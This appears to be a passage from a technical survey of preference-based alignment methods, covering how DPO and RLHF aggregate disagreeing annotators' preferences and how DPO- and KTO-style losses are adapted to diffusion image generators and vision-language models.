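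In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) note that a mathematical solution with one arithmetic slip gets the same "rejected" label as one that is wrong throughout. They therefore have a language model score each solution from 0 to 1, with about 0.5 for a sound argument with a slip and 0.2 for a fundamentally flawed one. They train first on pairs that compare the best strategy for a problem with each alternative, then on pairs that carry out the same strategy with more and less care. If pairs differed in both strategy and care, a good strategy carried out badly might lose to a poor one carried out well, and the label wouldn't show which difference mattered. Seven models trained this way chose the best strategy 68–78% of the time, up from 35–46%, and their accuracy rose by up to 6.6 points on familiar types of problem.

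Pairs that differ at only one step show which step decided the rater's choice, but not why. A rater might choose High because the task is due tomorrow, or because High is usually the safer answer. Both reasons produce the same label, so they can only be told apart using pairs from other situations, where they lead to different choices.

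## Disagreement between people and preferences that fit no single score

People also choose for different reasons, and most preference datasets don't record who made each choice. RLHF and DPO treat disagreement between annotators as noise around a single shared set of scores, although some annotators disagree because they want different things.

### How pooled comparisons rank responses

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule, when people's choices depend on something missing from the data, such as who they are. A response's Borda count is the proportion of people who would choose it over another response, averaged over all the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of responses that are equally common in the data, and a model that can give any response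 any score.

The result follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted total of wins equals its observed total. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the response with the most wins must have the highest score.

Borda count can rank another option above the majority's favourite. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. The table shows the votes in each pairwise comparison, and its last column gives the scores that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, with green set to zero.

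| Colour | Votes against red | Votes against blue | Votes against green | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1.55 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 | 1.24 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 | 0 |

Red comes first, although three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours. The scores predict that 58% of people would choose red over blue, but only 40% would. Without green, blue would come first, so adding the least popular colour changes the winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated 2,048 comparisons from these preferences and used them to train Gemma 2 2B with RLHF. The model answered red almost every time. When they left green out, it answered blue.

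Red may still be the right answer, because everybody ranks it first or second, while two people put blue last. If a first choice is worth 1, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0, red has an average value of 0.7 and blue 0.6. If a second choice is worth only 0.1, blue leads by 0.6 to 0.46. The comparisons are the same in both cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone.

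Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary assistant for college applicants. Most of its customers have high incomes and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. The few who need a grant would benefit greatly from the information, but pooled training teaches the assistant to leave it out. Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less weight than averaging values would. *The Sign Estimator*, a paper on pooling feedback from people who disagree, also finds that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. They show that pooling does rank responses by average value when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution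 for every response.

Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. Suppose the two people who put red first actually rank blue second. If they answer honestly, blue wins by 8 votes to 7. If they claim to prefer green to blue, blue loses two votes and red wins by 7 to 6.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that with enough data, DPO's implicit rewards also rank responses by Borda count, measured against the other responses in the dataset. The ranking can therefore depend on which responses developers sampled. In one of their examples, one group values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value. DPO favours it when the third response makes up 2% of the data, but favours the first when that share is 4%.

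Pooling can also favour a response that nobody likes much. Suppose a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. DPO's implicit reward is highest for medium summaries, even though their average value is the lowest. With the values in Shirali and colleagues' example, however, medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons with each alternative, so their implicit reward would be only very slightly higher.

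### Hidden groups and choices among three

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves that no algorithm can always identify groups with different preferences from pooled data if each person makes only one choice between two responses. For example, if half of people want long answers and the other half want short ones equally strongly, every comparison splits 50–50. The split would be the same if nobody cared about length, or if both groups cared twice as much. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines a related ambiguity, in which disagreement may come from lasting differences between people or from ties hidden by a forced choice.

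Choices among three responses can distinguish these cases. Suppose that short, medium and long answers are worth −2, 0 and 2 to one half of the population and 2, 0 and −2 to the other half. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the first half chooses the long answer 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the short one 2%. Across the whole population, the long and short answers each get 44% of the choices and the medium one gets 12%. If nobody cared about length, each would get a third. If both groups cared half as much, the medium answer would get 24%.

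Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics under which having each person in a large population choose once among three responses is enough to recover the full distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that choices follow the Plackett-Luce model, and that the responses shown vary widely and don't depend on who sees them. Whether the result extends to more general reward functions is an open question.

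The theorem also strengthens the case for keeping rankings whole. Splitting a ranking into pairs loses little information if everyone has the same scores. If people's scores differ, a ranking also records which preferences occur together in one person, and pooling the separate pairs discards that information.

The researchers developed EM-DPO, which uses such data to train several policies at once. It estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each group from how well each policy's implicit rewards predict that annotator's choices. It then trains every policy with DPO, weighting annotators' choices by these probabilities, and repeats both steps.

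The test used simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each person made one choice. For the two opposite personalities, the best-matching policy predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of held-out choices after training on pairs, and 58.4% for both after training on choices among three. Policies trained with the true group labels reached 76.0% and 77.3%. Three-way choices helped, but the policies trained on them still missed most of the differences between the groups. Some of the gain may come simply from each choice covering more responses.

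In a second test, simulated people from four countries each answered 32 survey questions. EM-DPO was at most half a percentage point more accurate than ordinary DPO on average. It also takes more work and computation, because developers must choose the number of groups, train and store a policy for each, and work out which policy suits a new user. If they can't tell which one suits the user, they can merge the policies into one that limits the loss to the worst-served group. On the survey data, the largest loss for any group was 1.73 with the merged policy, compared with 3.18 with ordinary DPO.

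### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how far a method can fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction, which is a modest standard for a model that serves many people. In their theory, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses according to the Bradley-Terry model, with scores equal to the utilities multiplied by a constant κ. The larger κ is, the more reliably people choose the response they like better. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

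With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

If people choose a response they value at 0 over one they value at 1 only 1% of the time, κ is 4.6 and D is 2.34. To see why, suppose 2.3% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The few people who like A choose it almost every time, while the majority barely cares and chooses almost at random. Every comparison therefore splits 50–50, and no method can identify A from the comparisons. Yet A's average utility is 0.023, which is 2.34 times that of every other response (0.0098).

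This theory assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, so RLHF and DPO have the same distortion. Without a KL limit, their distortion is at most D², or 5.5 in the example, and at least roughly κ when κ is large. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially with κ, and it has no upper bound if the two responses in a pair aren't sampled independently.

The exponential case arises when the responses in the data differ from those the policy can produce. Suppose there are three responses and κ is 4.6. Of the people comparing them, 96% value A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 4% value B at 1 and the rest at 0. About 70% of people would choose A over B, and A's average utility is 0.21 compared with 0.04 for B. But if nearly all the comparisons involve C, the scores of A and B depend on how often they beat C. B does so 4.9% of the time and A 4.6%, so B gets the higher score.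 This matters if the reference model almost never writes C, because the KL limit then leaves a choice between A and B, and training favours B.

These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF can perform this badly when the responses in the data come from the reference model. According to this analysis, reusing responses from other models is riskier.

### Preferences that no score represents

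Even if developers knew exactly how many people preferred each response to every other, there might be no set of scores that fits. The best-known case is a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks the colours red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Bradley-Terry training gives all three colours the same score and so predicts an even split in every comparison.

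Preferences can also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. If 70% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the rest rank them C, B, A, then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C 70% of the time each. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between A and C must be the sum of the other two gaps, so A should beat C 84% of the time. The best-fitting scores predict 64% for each neighbouring pair and 76% for A against C.

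Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how badly preferences fit the model. They take the log-odds of each choice, f(y, y′) = log[P(y ≻ y′)/P(y′ ≻ y)], and add them up around a triangle of responses:

$$c = f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1).$$

If every f is a difference between two scores, the sum c is zero. For the preferences at 70%, c is 0.85, and for the colour cycle it is 2.08. The triangle-curl is the average of c² over triples of responses drawn at random from the data's distribution, and it is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

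Their main theorem divides DPO's excess loss, compared with a predictor that can treat each pair separately, into three parts:

$$\text{excess loss} \;\le\; \text{network error} + \text{sampling error} + \tfrac{1}{24}\,(\text{triangle-curl}).$$

A larger network can reduce the first part and more data can reduce the second, but neither affects the third. Wills and colleagues also prove that if the scores are bounded and no preference is close to unanimous, a positive triangle-curl leaves some excess loss that no network can remove.

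The consequences for accuracy are less certain. Wills and colleagues count a pair as correct if the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. The shortfall from the best possible accuracy is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. In the 70% example, with the three responses equally common, the triangle-curl is 0.16 and the bound allows a shortfall of about 11 percentage points, but the actual shortfall is zero because DPO gets the order right and only the strengths wrong. In the colour cycle, DPO does lose accuracy. Its equal scores do no better than guessing, while a predictor that treats each pair separately would be right 67% of the time. Even the best possible ranking would be right only 56% of the time.

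Nobody can yet say how common large misfits are in real datasets, because Wills and colleagues leave methods for estimating the triangle-curl to future work.

A separate reward model has the same problems if it gives each response one score and learns from the same anonymous pairs. It ranks by Borda count, can't detect hidden groups and can't represent a cycle. It can help when the policy is too restricted to express the right scores, but in these examples the problem is the scores themselves.

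### Using information about who chose

Reward models have an advantage once developers record which annotator made each choice. According to Shirali and colleagues, two choices from the same person are enough to correct part of DPO's error. If every group labels every pair, a different loss can also find the policy with the highest average reward. But this loss uses only the pairs on which all the groups agree, and the researchers prove that no loss that trains a policy directly can use the other pairs and still guarantee that result. Developers can use all the pairs if they train a reward model for each group and average the scores, but they then have several models to train and store.

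A reward model can still estimate where people disagree without knowing who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues train it to predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of one. They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which quality each comparison was judged on. They also collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A model that predicted ranges did so for 13.4% when the researchers used the bottom of each range as the score. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Using the bottom of the range penalises any response that people disagree about, including one that a minority badly needs.

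A model can also answer people differently if it is given the groups they belong to. Suppose half of users value only response A and the other half only response B. Any policy that treats everyone alike satisfies half of them on average, while one that uses group membership can satisfy everyone. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a single policy that takes group membership as an input. With enough data, its distortion is at most D for every group, even when groups overlap. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups.

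This approach depends on choosing groups in advance that predict people's tastes. If they don't, the worst-case guarantee is no better than before. The error for each group also shrinks with the number of comparisons from that group, so a group that makes up 1% of users needs a total dataset 50 times as large to reach the same error as a group that makes up half of them.

### Maximal lotteries and games

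Developers can also train for win rates instead of scores. IPO does this in part, but it measures the win rate against a fixed set of responses, which is again the Borda count. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other distribution. One always exists, because it is the equilibrium strategy of a game in which two players each pick a response and the player whose response more people prefer wins points equal to the margin.

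In the example with five people, the maximal lottery always picks blue, with or without green. In the colour cycle, it picks each colour a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models and limits how far both players can move from the reference model. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with a method of this kind, its answers closely matched the maximal lottery in both cases. The RLHF model always answered green in the cycle.

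Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of exactly D, the lowest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. The result holds for any KL limit and any way of sampling the pairs. In the proof, the trained policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it could not do so if its average utility were less than 1/D of that policy's.

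The method loses much of DPO's simplicity because training becomes a game again, in which the policy usually has to play against itself by generating responses for a judge to compare. It also follows the majority's preference, however weak that preference is, and would still leave out the information about Pell Grants.

Nash learning can also remove variety, as Cai and Zheng (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, a model trained this way without a KL limit always gives the first, even when asked again. Training a separate model for each user would solve this, but they consider it prohibitively expensive, so they propose a game with k + 1 players that trains one model to give k varied responses, from which the user picks one. The probability that the user prefers at least one of these to any single competing response is then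 at least k/(k + 1), and no method can guarantee more. Three responses guarantee 75% and nine guarantee 90%, but the model has to generate them all, and either the user has to read them or a second model has to predict which one the user would choose.

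## Pairs and single labels in image generators and vision-language models

DPO and KTO both use the probability of a response under the policy and the reference model, which is easy to calculate for a language model. Most image generators are diffusion models, which build an image gradually. The probability of a finished image is impractical to calculate for these models, so researchers had to derive new versions of both losses. Models that read images and write text can use the original losses, but they may learn from the words and ignore the picture.

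### From noise to an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The training program takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

The constant ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t goes from 1 to T, so x_T is almost pure noise. When ᾱ_t is 0.64, the mixture contains 0.8 times the image and 0.6 times the noise. A network, ε_θ, predicts the noise from the mixture, the step number and the text prompt c. Training minimises the squared error of this prediction.

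To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step, the network's prediction sets the centre of a normal distribution, and the model samples a slightly cleaner image from it. The probability of each step is easy to calculate, and so is that of a complete path from noise to image, which is a product over the steps. But infinitely many paths can end in the same image, and its probability is the integral over all of them:

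$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p_\theta(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T \mid c)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T.$$

DPO's implicit reward contains the logarithm of this integral.

### Deriving Diffusion-DPO

Wallace, Dang and colleagues found a way round the integral in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey of the field, set out the main steps. The derivation treats the whole path as the response. Write ρ for the log of a path's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. People see only the finished images, so the loss averages over the paths that could have produced each one:

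$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{paths}}\big[\rho(x^w_{0:T}) - \rho(x^l_{0:T})\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Here x^w is the chosen image and x^l the rejected one. Each ρ is a sum of T terms, one per denoising step, and computing them all for every update would take too much memory and time. However, a sum of T terms is T times their average, and −log σ is a convex function, so its value at an average is never greater than the average of its values. Taking the average outside the function gives an upper bound on the loss:

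$$L \le -\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta T\big[\rho_t^w - \rho_t^l\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}.$$

Training can now pick one step at random for each update, but the bound can be loose. If a path had two steps with margins of 4 and −2, the loss at the average margin of 1 would be 0.31, while the average of the two losses would be 1.07.

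One obstacle remains, because sampling the paths by which the policy might have reached a given image is also impractical. Wallace and colleagues replaced them with the noising process, which only requires adding noise to the image. All the distributions involved are then normal, and the log-ratios reduce to differences in squared error. Let D be the policy's denoising error on an image minus the reference model's:

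$$D(x) = \|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2 - \|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2.$$

The final loss is

$$L_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega\,\big[D(x^w) - D(x^l)\big]\Big)\Big],$$

where ω is a weight for the step, usually constant. An image's implicit reward is now a measure of how much better the policy denoises it than the reference model does. Suppose the reference model's error is 0.100 on both images, the policy's errors are 0.098 on the chosen one and 0.101 on the rejected one, and the constants multiply to 1,000. The margin is 3 and the loss is 0.05.

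The loss applies the same label to every denoising step. But different stages of denoising shape different aspects of an image, and a person may have chosen the image for an aspect that only some of the steps determined. Liu and colleagues' survey describes several later methods that give each step its own preference signal.

### The SDXL experiment and its data

Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open image generator from Stability AI, on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which online users wrote prompts and chose between two images. According to *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), the images came from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned version of the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from a test version of SDXL. Wallace and colleagues dropped the roughly 12% of comparisons that were ties. *ToPO* (2026), which also dropped ties, reports that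 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts remained.

People preferred the trained model's images to the original SDXL's in 70.0% of comparisons on the PartiPrompts prompt set and 64.7% on the HPSv2 set. Results from automatic judges are more mixed. In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), Diffusion-DPO beat SDXL in 67–75% of comparisons on three prompt sets when scored by PickScore, a reward model also trained on Pick-a-Pic, but in 51–59% when scored by a classifier that rates only how an image looks.

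Stability AI then used the method in Stable Diffusion 3. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) reports training small adapters on the 2- and 8-billion-parameter base models for a few thousand steps. In a study with 128 captions and about three voters per comparison, people preferred the resulting images, which were generally more attractive and had better spelling in any text.

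Much of Pick-a-Pic may be unnecessary for this kind of training. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that PickScore gave the two images in most pairs similar scores. Many of these pairs differed mainly in style, so another person might well have chosen the other image. The researchers selected 5,000 pairs with large score gaps and varied, well-written prompts. Annotators preferred SDXL trained on these pairs to the released version trained on the full dataset by 54.8% to 37.0%, and training took 18 GPU-hours instead of about 1,760. The two models also used different training settings, so the choice of data may not explain the whole difference.

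The same study found that training on the full dataset of users' choices made a model produce at least 30% more harmful images, mostly sexual ones, for neutral prompts such as "a woman standing". A model trained on the filtered pairs produced fewer harmful images than the original model. The researchers used only three prompts and labelled the images themselves, but the result is consistent with Ivison and colleagues' finding that training on volunteers' votes on chatbot responses also made models less safe.

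People also disagree about what an image generator should refuse to draw. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) therefore give the model a description of the user. In their dataset, the same pair of images can have opposite labels, with the milder image chosen for a user who bans the subject and the explicit one for a user who allows it. Without the descriptions, these labels would contradict each other. The work shows that one generator can follow different limits, but it provides little evidence of where real people would set them, because a language model simulated the 1,000 users.

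### One label per image

Diffusion-KTO needs only a good or bad label on each image. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, apply KTO to one denoising step at a time, maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t}\left[\sigma\!\left(s\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)} - Q_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)\right)\right],$$

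where s is 1 for a good image and −1 for a bad one. The reference point Q_ref works as in KTO for text.

Li and colleagues took their labels from Pick-a-Pic, counting an image as good if it had won at least one comparison and as bad otherwise. This gave 237,530 good images and 690,538 bad ones. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images with Diffusion-KTO, drawing good images 80% of the time, and then asked people to compare its images with those of other models on 100 prompts. Diffusion-KTO won 75% of comparisons against the original model, 72% against supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images, and 69% against the released Diffusion-DPO model.

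The study collected 300 judgements in total. If each comparison had about 100, the margin of error is around nine percentage points, so the lead over Diffusion-DPO is probably real. Its size varied with the automatic judge used. Diffusion-KTO beat Diffusion-DPO in 78.4% of comparisons when scored by ImageReward, a reward model trained on human choices, but in only 51.6% when scored by HPS v2, another such model.

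It is less clear that single labels explain the result, since these labels came from split pairs. Drawing good images 80% of the time also gave them four times the total weight of the bad ones, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a ratio of at most 1.5 for text. This makes Diffusion-KTO more like supervised training on good images, which works unusually well for this model. The next table shows this with average scores on the HPSv2 prompts, reported by Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Diffusion-SDPO*.

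| Training | SD 1.5: HPS v2 | SD 1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: HPS v2 | SDXL: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | −0.05 | 0.290 | 0.90 |
| Supervised, chosen images only | 0.284 | 0.66 | 0.288 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 0.277 | 0.56 | – | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.274 | 0.17 | 0.293 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with SDPO | 0.283 | 0.62 | 0.294 | 1.03 |

Supervised training on the chosen images improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 far more than Diffusion-DPO did, but made SDXL worse. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) also reports that supervised training often leaves SDXL below its starting point. This is probably because Pick-a-Pic's images came from models better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 but no better than the finished SDXL. Diffusion-KTO's advantage on the older model may therefore not carry over to stronger ones. But people preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to those of the supervised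 model, so the bad examples or the shape of the loss apparently helped too.

### When both images get worse

Diffusion-DPO has its own form of likelihood displacement. Its loss depends only on D(x^w) − D(x^l), which can fall while both errors rise if the error on the rejected image rises faster. Fu and colleagues observed this when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5. The margin kept growing, but the model became worse at reconstructing both the chosen and the rejected images. With longer training, its pictures developed oversaturated colours and damaged textures.

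The cause is a conflict between the two gradients. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the errors on the chosen and rejected images. An update that lowers the first error and raises the second, with a weight λ on the rejected image, moves the parameters by −η(g_w − λg_l), where η is the step size. To a first approximation, the error on the chosen image changes by

$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \lambda\, g_w \cdot g_l\big).$$

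Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the error on the chosen and rejected images, and let λ be the weight on the rejected image's term. If g_w · g_l is negative or zero, raising the error on the rejected image cannot increase the error on the chosen one. If it is positive, the update avoids increasing the chosen image's error only when λ is at most ‖g_w‖²/(g_w · g_l). For example, if g_w is (1, 0) and g_l is (2, 1), their dot product is 2 and the limit is 1/2. DPO weights the two terms equally, so λ is 1 and the error on the chosen image rises.

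Diffusion-SDPO sets the weight on the rejected image's gradient at each update to

$$\lambda = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w \cdot g_l},$$

and restricts it to between 0 and 1. The constant μ adds a safety margin. In the example, a μ of 0.6, the setting for SDXL, gives a weight of 0.2. DPO-Shift also weakens the rejected response, but by the same factor in every update.

Calculating the gradients of all the parameters separately would make training about 72% slower. Fu and colleagues instead use the gradients with respect to the network's output, which the program has already computed, and rely on μ to compensate for the difference. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it also holds only for small steps.

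On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the change more than tripled Diffusion-DPO's ImageReward score, from 0.17 to 0.62, but supervised training still scored slightly higher on both measures in the table. This model used a μ of 0.9, which cuts the rejected image's weight to a tenth of its safe limit whenever the gradients conflict, so much of the gain may come from moving towards supervised training. On SDXL, where supervised training does harm, Diffusion-SDPO improved only slightly on Diffusion-DPO. It did help Ovis-U1, a newer 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images, raising its score on the GEdit-EN editing benchmark from 6.42 to 6.60, compared with 6.43 for ordinary DPO. All these scores come from automatic judges.

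### Reinforcement learning for image generators

Reinforcement learning avoids the integral in another way. DDPO, one of the early methods in Liu and colleagues' survey, treats each denoising step as an action with a known probability. The model generates an image, a reward function scores it, and training raises or lowers the probability of every step that led to it. Other methods calculate the gradient of a reward model's score with respect to the image and pass it back through the denoising steps. These methods learn faster than trial and error, but they need a differentiable reward model and a lot of memory, and the generator can easily learn to produce poor images that score highly.

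Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching. They learn a velocity, the direction in which a noisy image should move to become a clean one, and normally follow it without randomness. The same starting noise then always leads to the same image, so the steps have no probabilities to adjust. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced this fixed path with a random one that produces the same distribution of images, which allowed GRPO to be used on groups of images.

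The gains on tasks with checkable results were large. Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which tests whether an image has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Accuracy at rendering text rose from 59% to 92%. Neither gain caused much loss of image quality or variety. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a successor, TempFlow-GRPO, reached 97% on GenEval in 3,800 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took 5,600 to reach 95%.

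Preference pairs have not produced a similar gain on GenEval. Ovis-U1 scored 0.89 before training, 0.88 after Diffusion-DPO and 0.89 after SDPO. But it had much less room to improve than the model trained with Flow-GRPO. It was also trained on pairs reflecting general preferences, while Flow-GRPO used a checker for the skill that GenEval measures. The contrast is therefore better evidence for rewarding a specific, checkable skill than for choosing GRPO over DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues found online DPO and GRPO about equally good at mathematics when both could use an answer checker.

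When the goal is to please people, a learned reward model has to replace the checker, and GRPO can exaggerate small differences between its scores. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, four images with scores of 3.00, 3.00, 3.01 and 3.01 get advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1, just as scores of 1, 1, 9 and 9 would. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) has a preference model compare the images in each group two at a time, and uses each image's win rate as its reward. This brings pairwise comparison back into reinforcement learning and ranks each group by Borda count.

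DPO can also train on newly generated images. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, an online version of Diffusion-DPO beat the original SDXL in 79.9% of comparisons on PartiPrompts, as scored by ImageReward. In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, Diffusion-DPO trained on the fixed Pick-a-Pic dataset won 69.3% by the same measure. These figures come from separate studies, but online training also did better for text. A method based on Nash learning won 86.7%. Nobody has yet run a comparison for images as controlled as Lanchantin and colleagues' for text, with the same model, prompts and reward for every method.

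### Learning from the text and ignoring the image

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes a text answer. DPO works on these answers without modification, with the image as part of the prompt. Developers often use it to stop models from describing things that are not in the picture.

Both answers in a pair come with the same image, so a model may learn to tell them apart from the text alone. Suppose the question is what is on a table, the chosen answer is "a bowl of fruit", and the rejected one is "a bowl of fruit and a vase of flowers". A model could reduce the loss by learning to look more carefully for vases, but it could reduce it just as well by learning to write shorter lists or mention flowers less often. In *mDPO* (2024), Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that removing the images from the preference data could leave the results of DPO much the same, so the model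 had apparently learned mostly from the text.

Their remedy is to add pairs in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. With v_w as the original image, v_l as an altered one and q as the question, the extra loss is

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid v_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid v_w,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid v_l,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid v_l,q)}\right)\right].$$

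The model can lower this loss only by responding to the difference between the images. If training makes "a bowl of fruit" more likely by the same factor whatever the image shows, the two terms rise equally, so the margin stays at zero and the loss at 0.693.

However, the added loss departs from DPO's derivation. The normalising constant Z depends on the whole prompt, including the image, so it no longer cancels when the images differ. The margin is therefore not a difference between two rewards in DPO's sense, and the case for the method depends on its empirical results.

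How the image is altered also matters. mDPO crops the original so that much of the relevant content is missing. According to *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (Blume, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026), V-DPO uses Stable Diffusion to change objects that the caption mentions. Cropping takes little compute, but the model may only need to detect that something is missing. Replacing a bowl of fruit with a bowl of bread requires the model to recognise the object, if the image generator makes the change convincingly and leaves no other traces.

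### Mixed preference optimisation in InternVL

The InternVL models, a family of open vision-language models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, combine pairs and single labels in one loss. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models via Mixed Preference Optimization*:

$$L = w_1 L_{\mathrm{DPO}} + w_2 L_{\mathrm{BCO}} + w_3 L_{\text{supervised}}.$$

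The weights w set the importance of each term. The BCO term adds an absolute measure of each response's quality to DPO's comparison between responses, and the supervised term counters likelihood displacement. BCO's labels come from split pairs, so a response labelled good may only be better than the one it was paired with. This matters less where the developers could check answers, because the chosen response then had the right answer and the rejected one had the wrong answer.

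For questions without a checkable answer, the developers made the rejected response by cutting the chosen response in half and having the model finish it without seeing the image. The shared first half cancels in DPO's margin, so the update depends only on the second halves, one written with the image and the other without it. During training, the prompt includes the same image for both responses, so DPO's derivation still applies.

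This training raised InternVL2-8B's accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical questions about images, from 58.3% to 67.0%, about the level of a model nearly ten times its size. The result supports combining the new data and mixed loss for reasoning, but it provides little evidence about human preferences because people didn't compare most of the responses.

### Ranked captions for video

Descriptions of a video can be wrong to different degrees. If a video shows a dog playing with a toy, "a cat playing with a toy" is a better caption than "a cat playing with a child", but a pair that sets the correct caption against either one records only which caption is better, not how wrong the other one is. Blume and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from ranked captions than from pairs.

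Each chain starts from a detailed, accurate caption. Claude 3.7 Sonnet introduced one visual error, such as a wrong object or action, then added another to the result, and so on. Every caption keeps the errors of the one before it, so the captions are ranked by accuracy without anyone having to judge them. They also keep nearly the same length and structure, which prevents the model from using style to identify the better one. This avoids the main weakness of delta learning, although an error may still be recognisable from the text alone if it makes the scene implausible.

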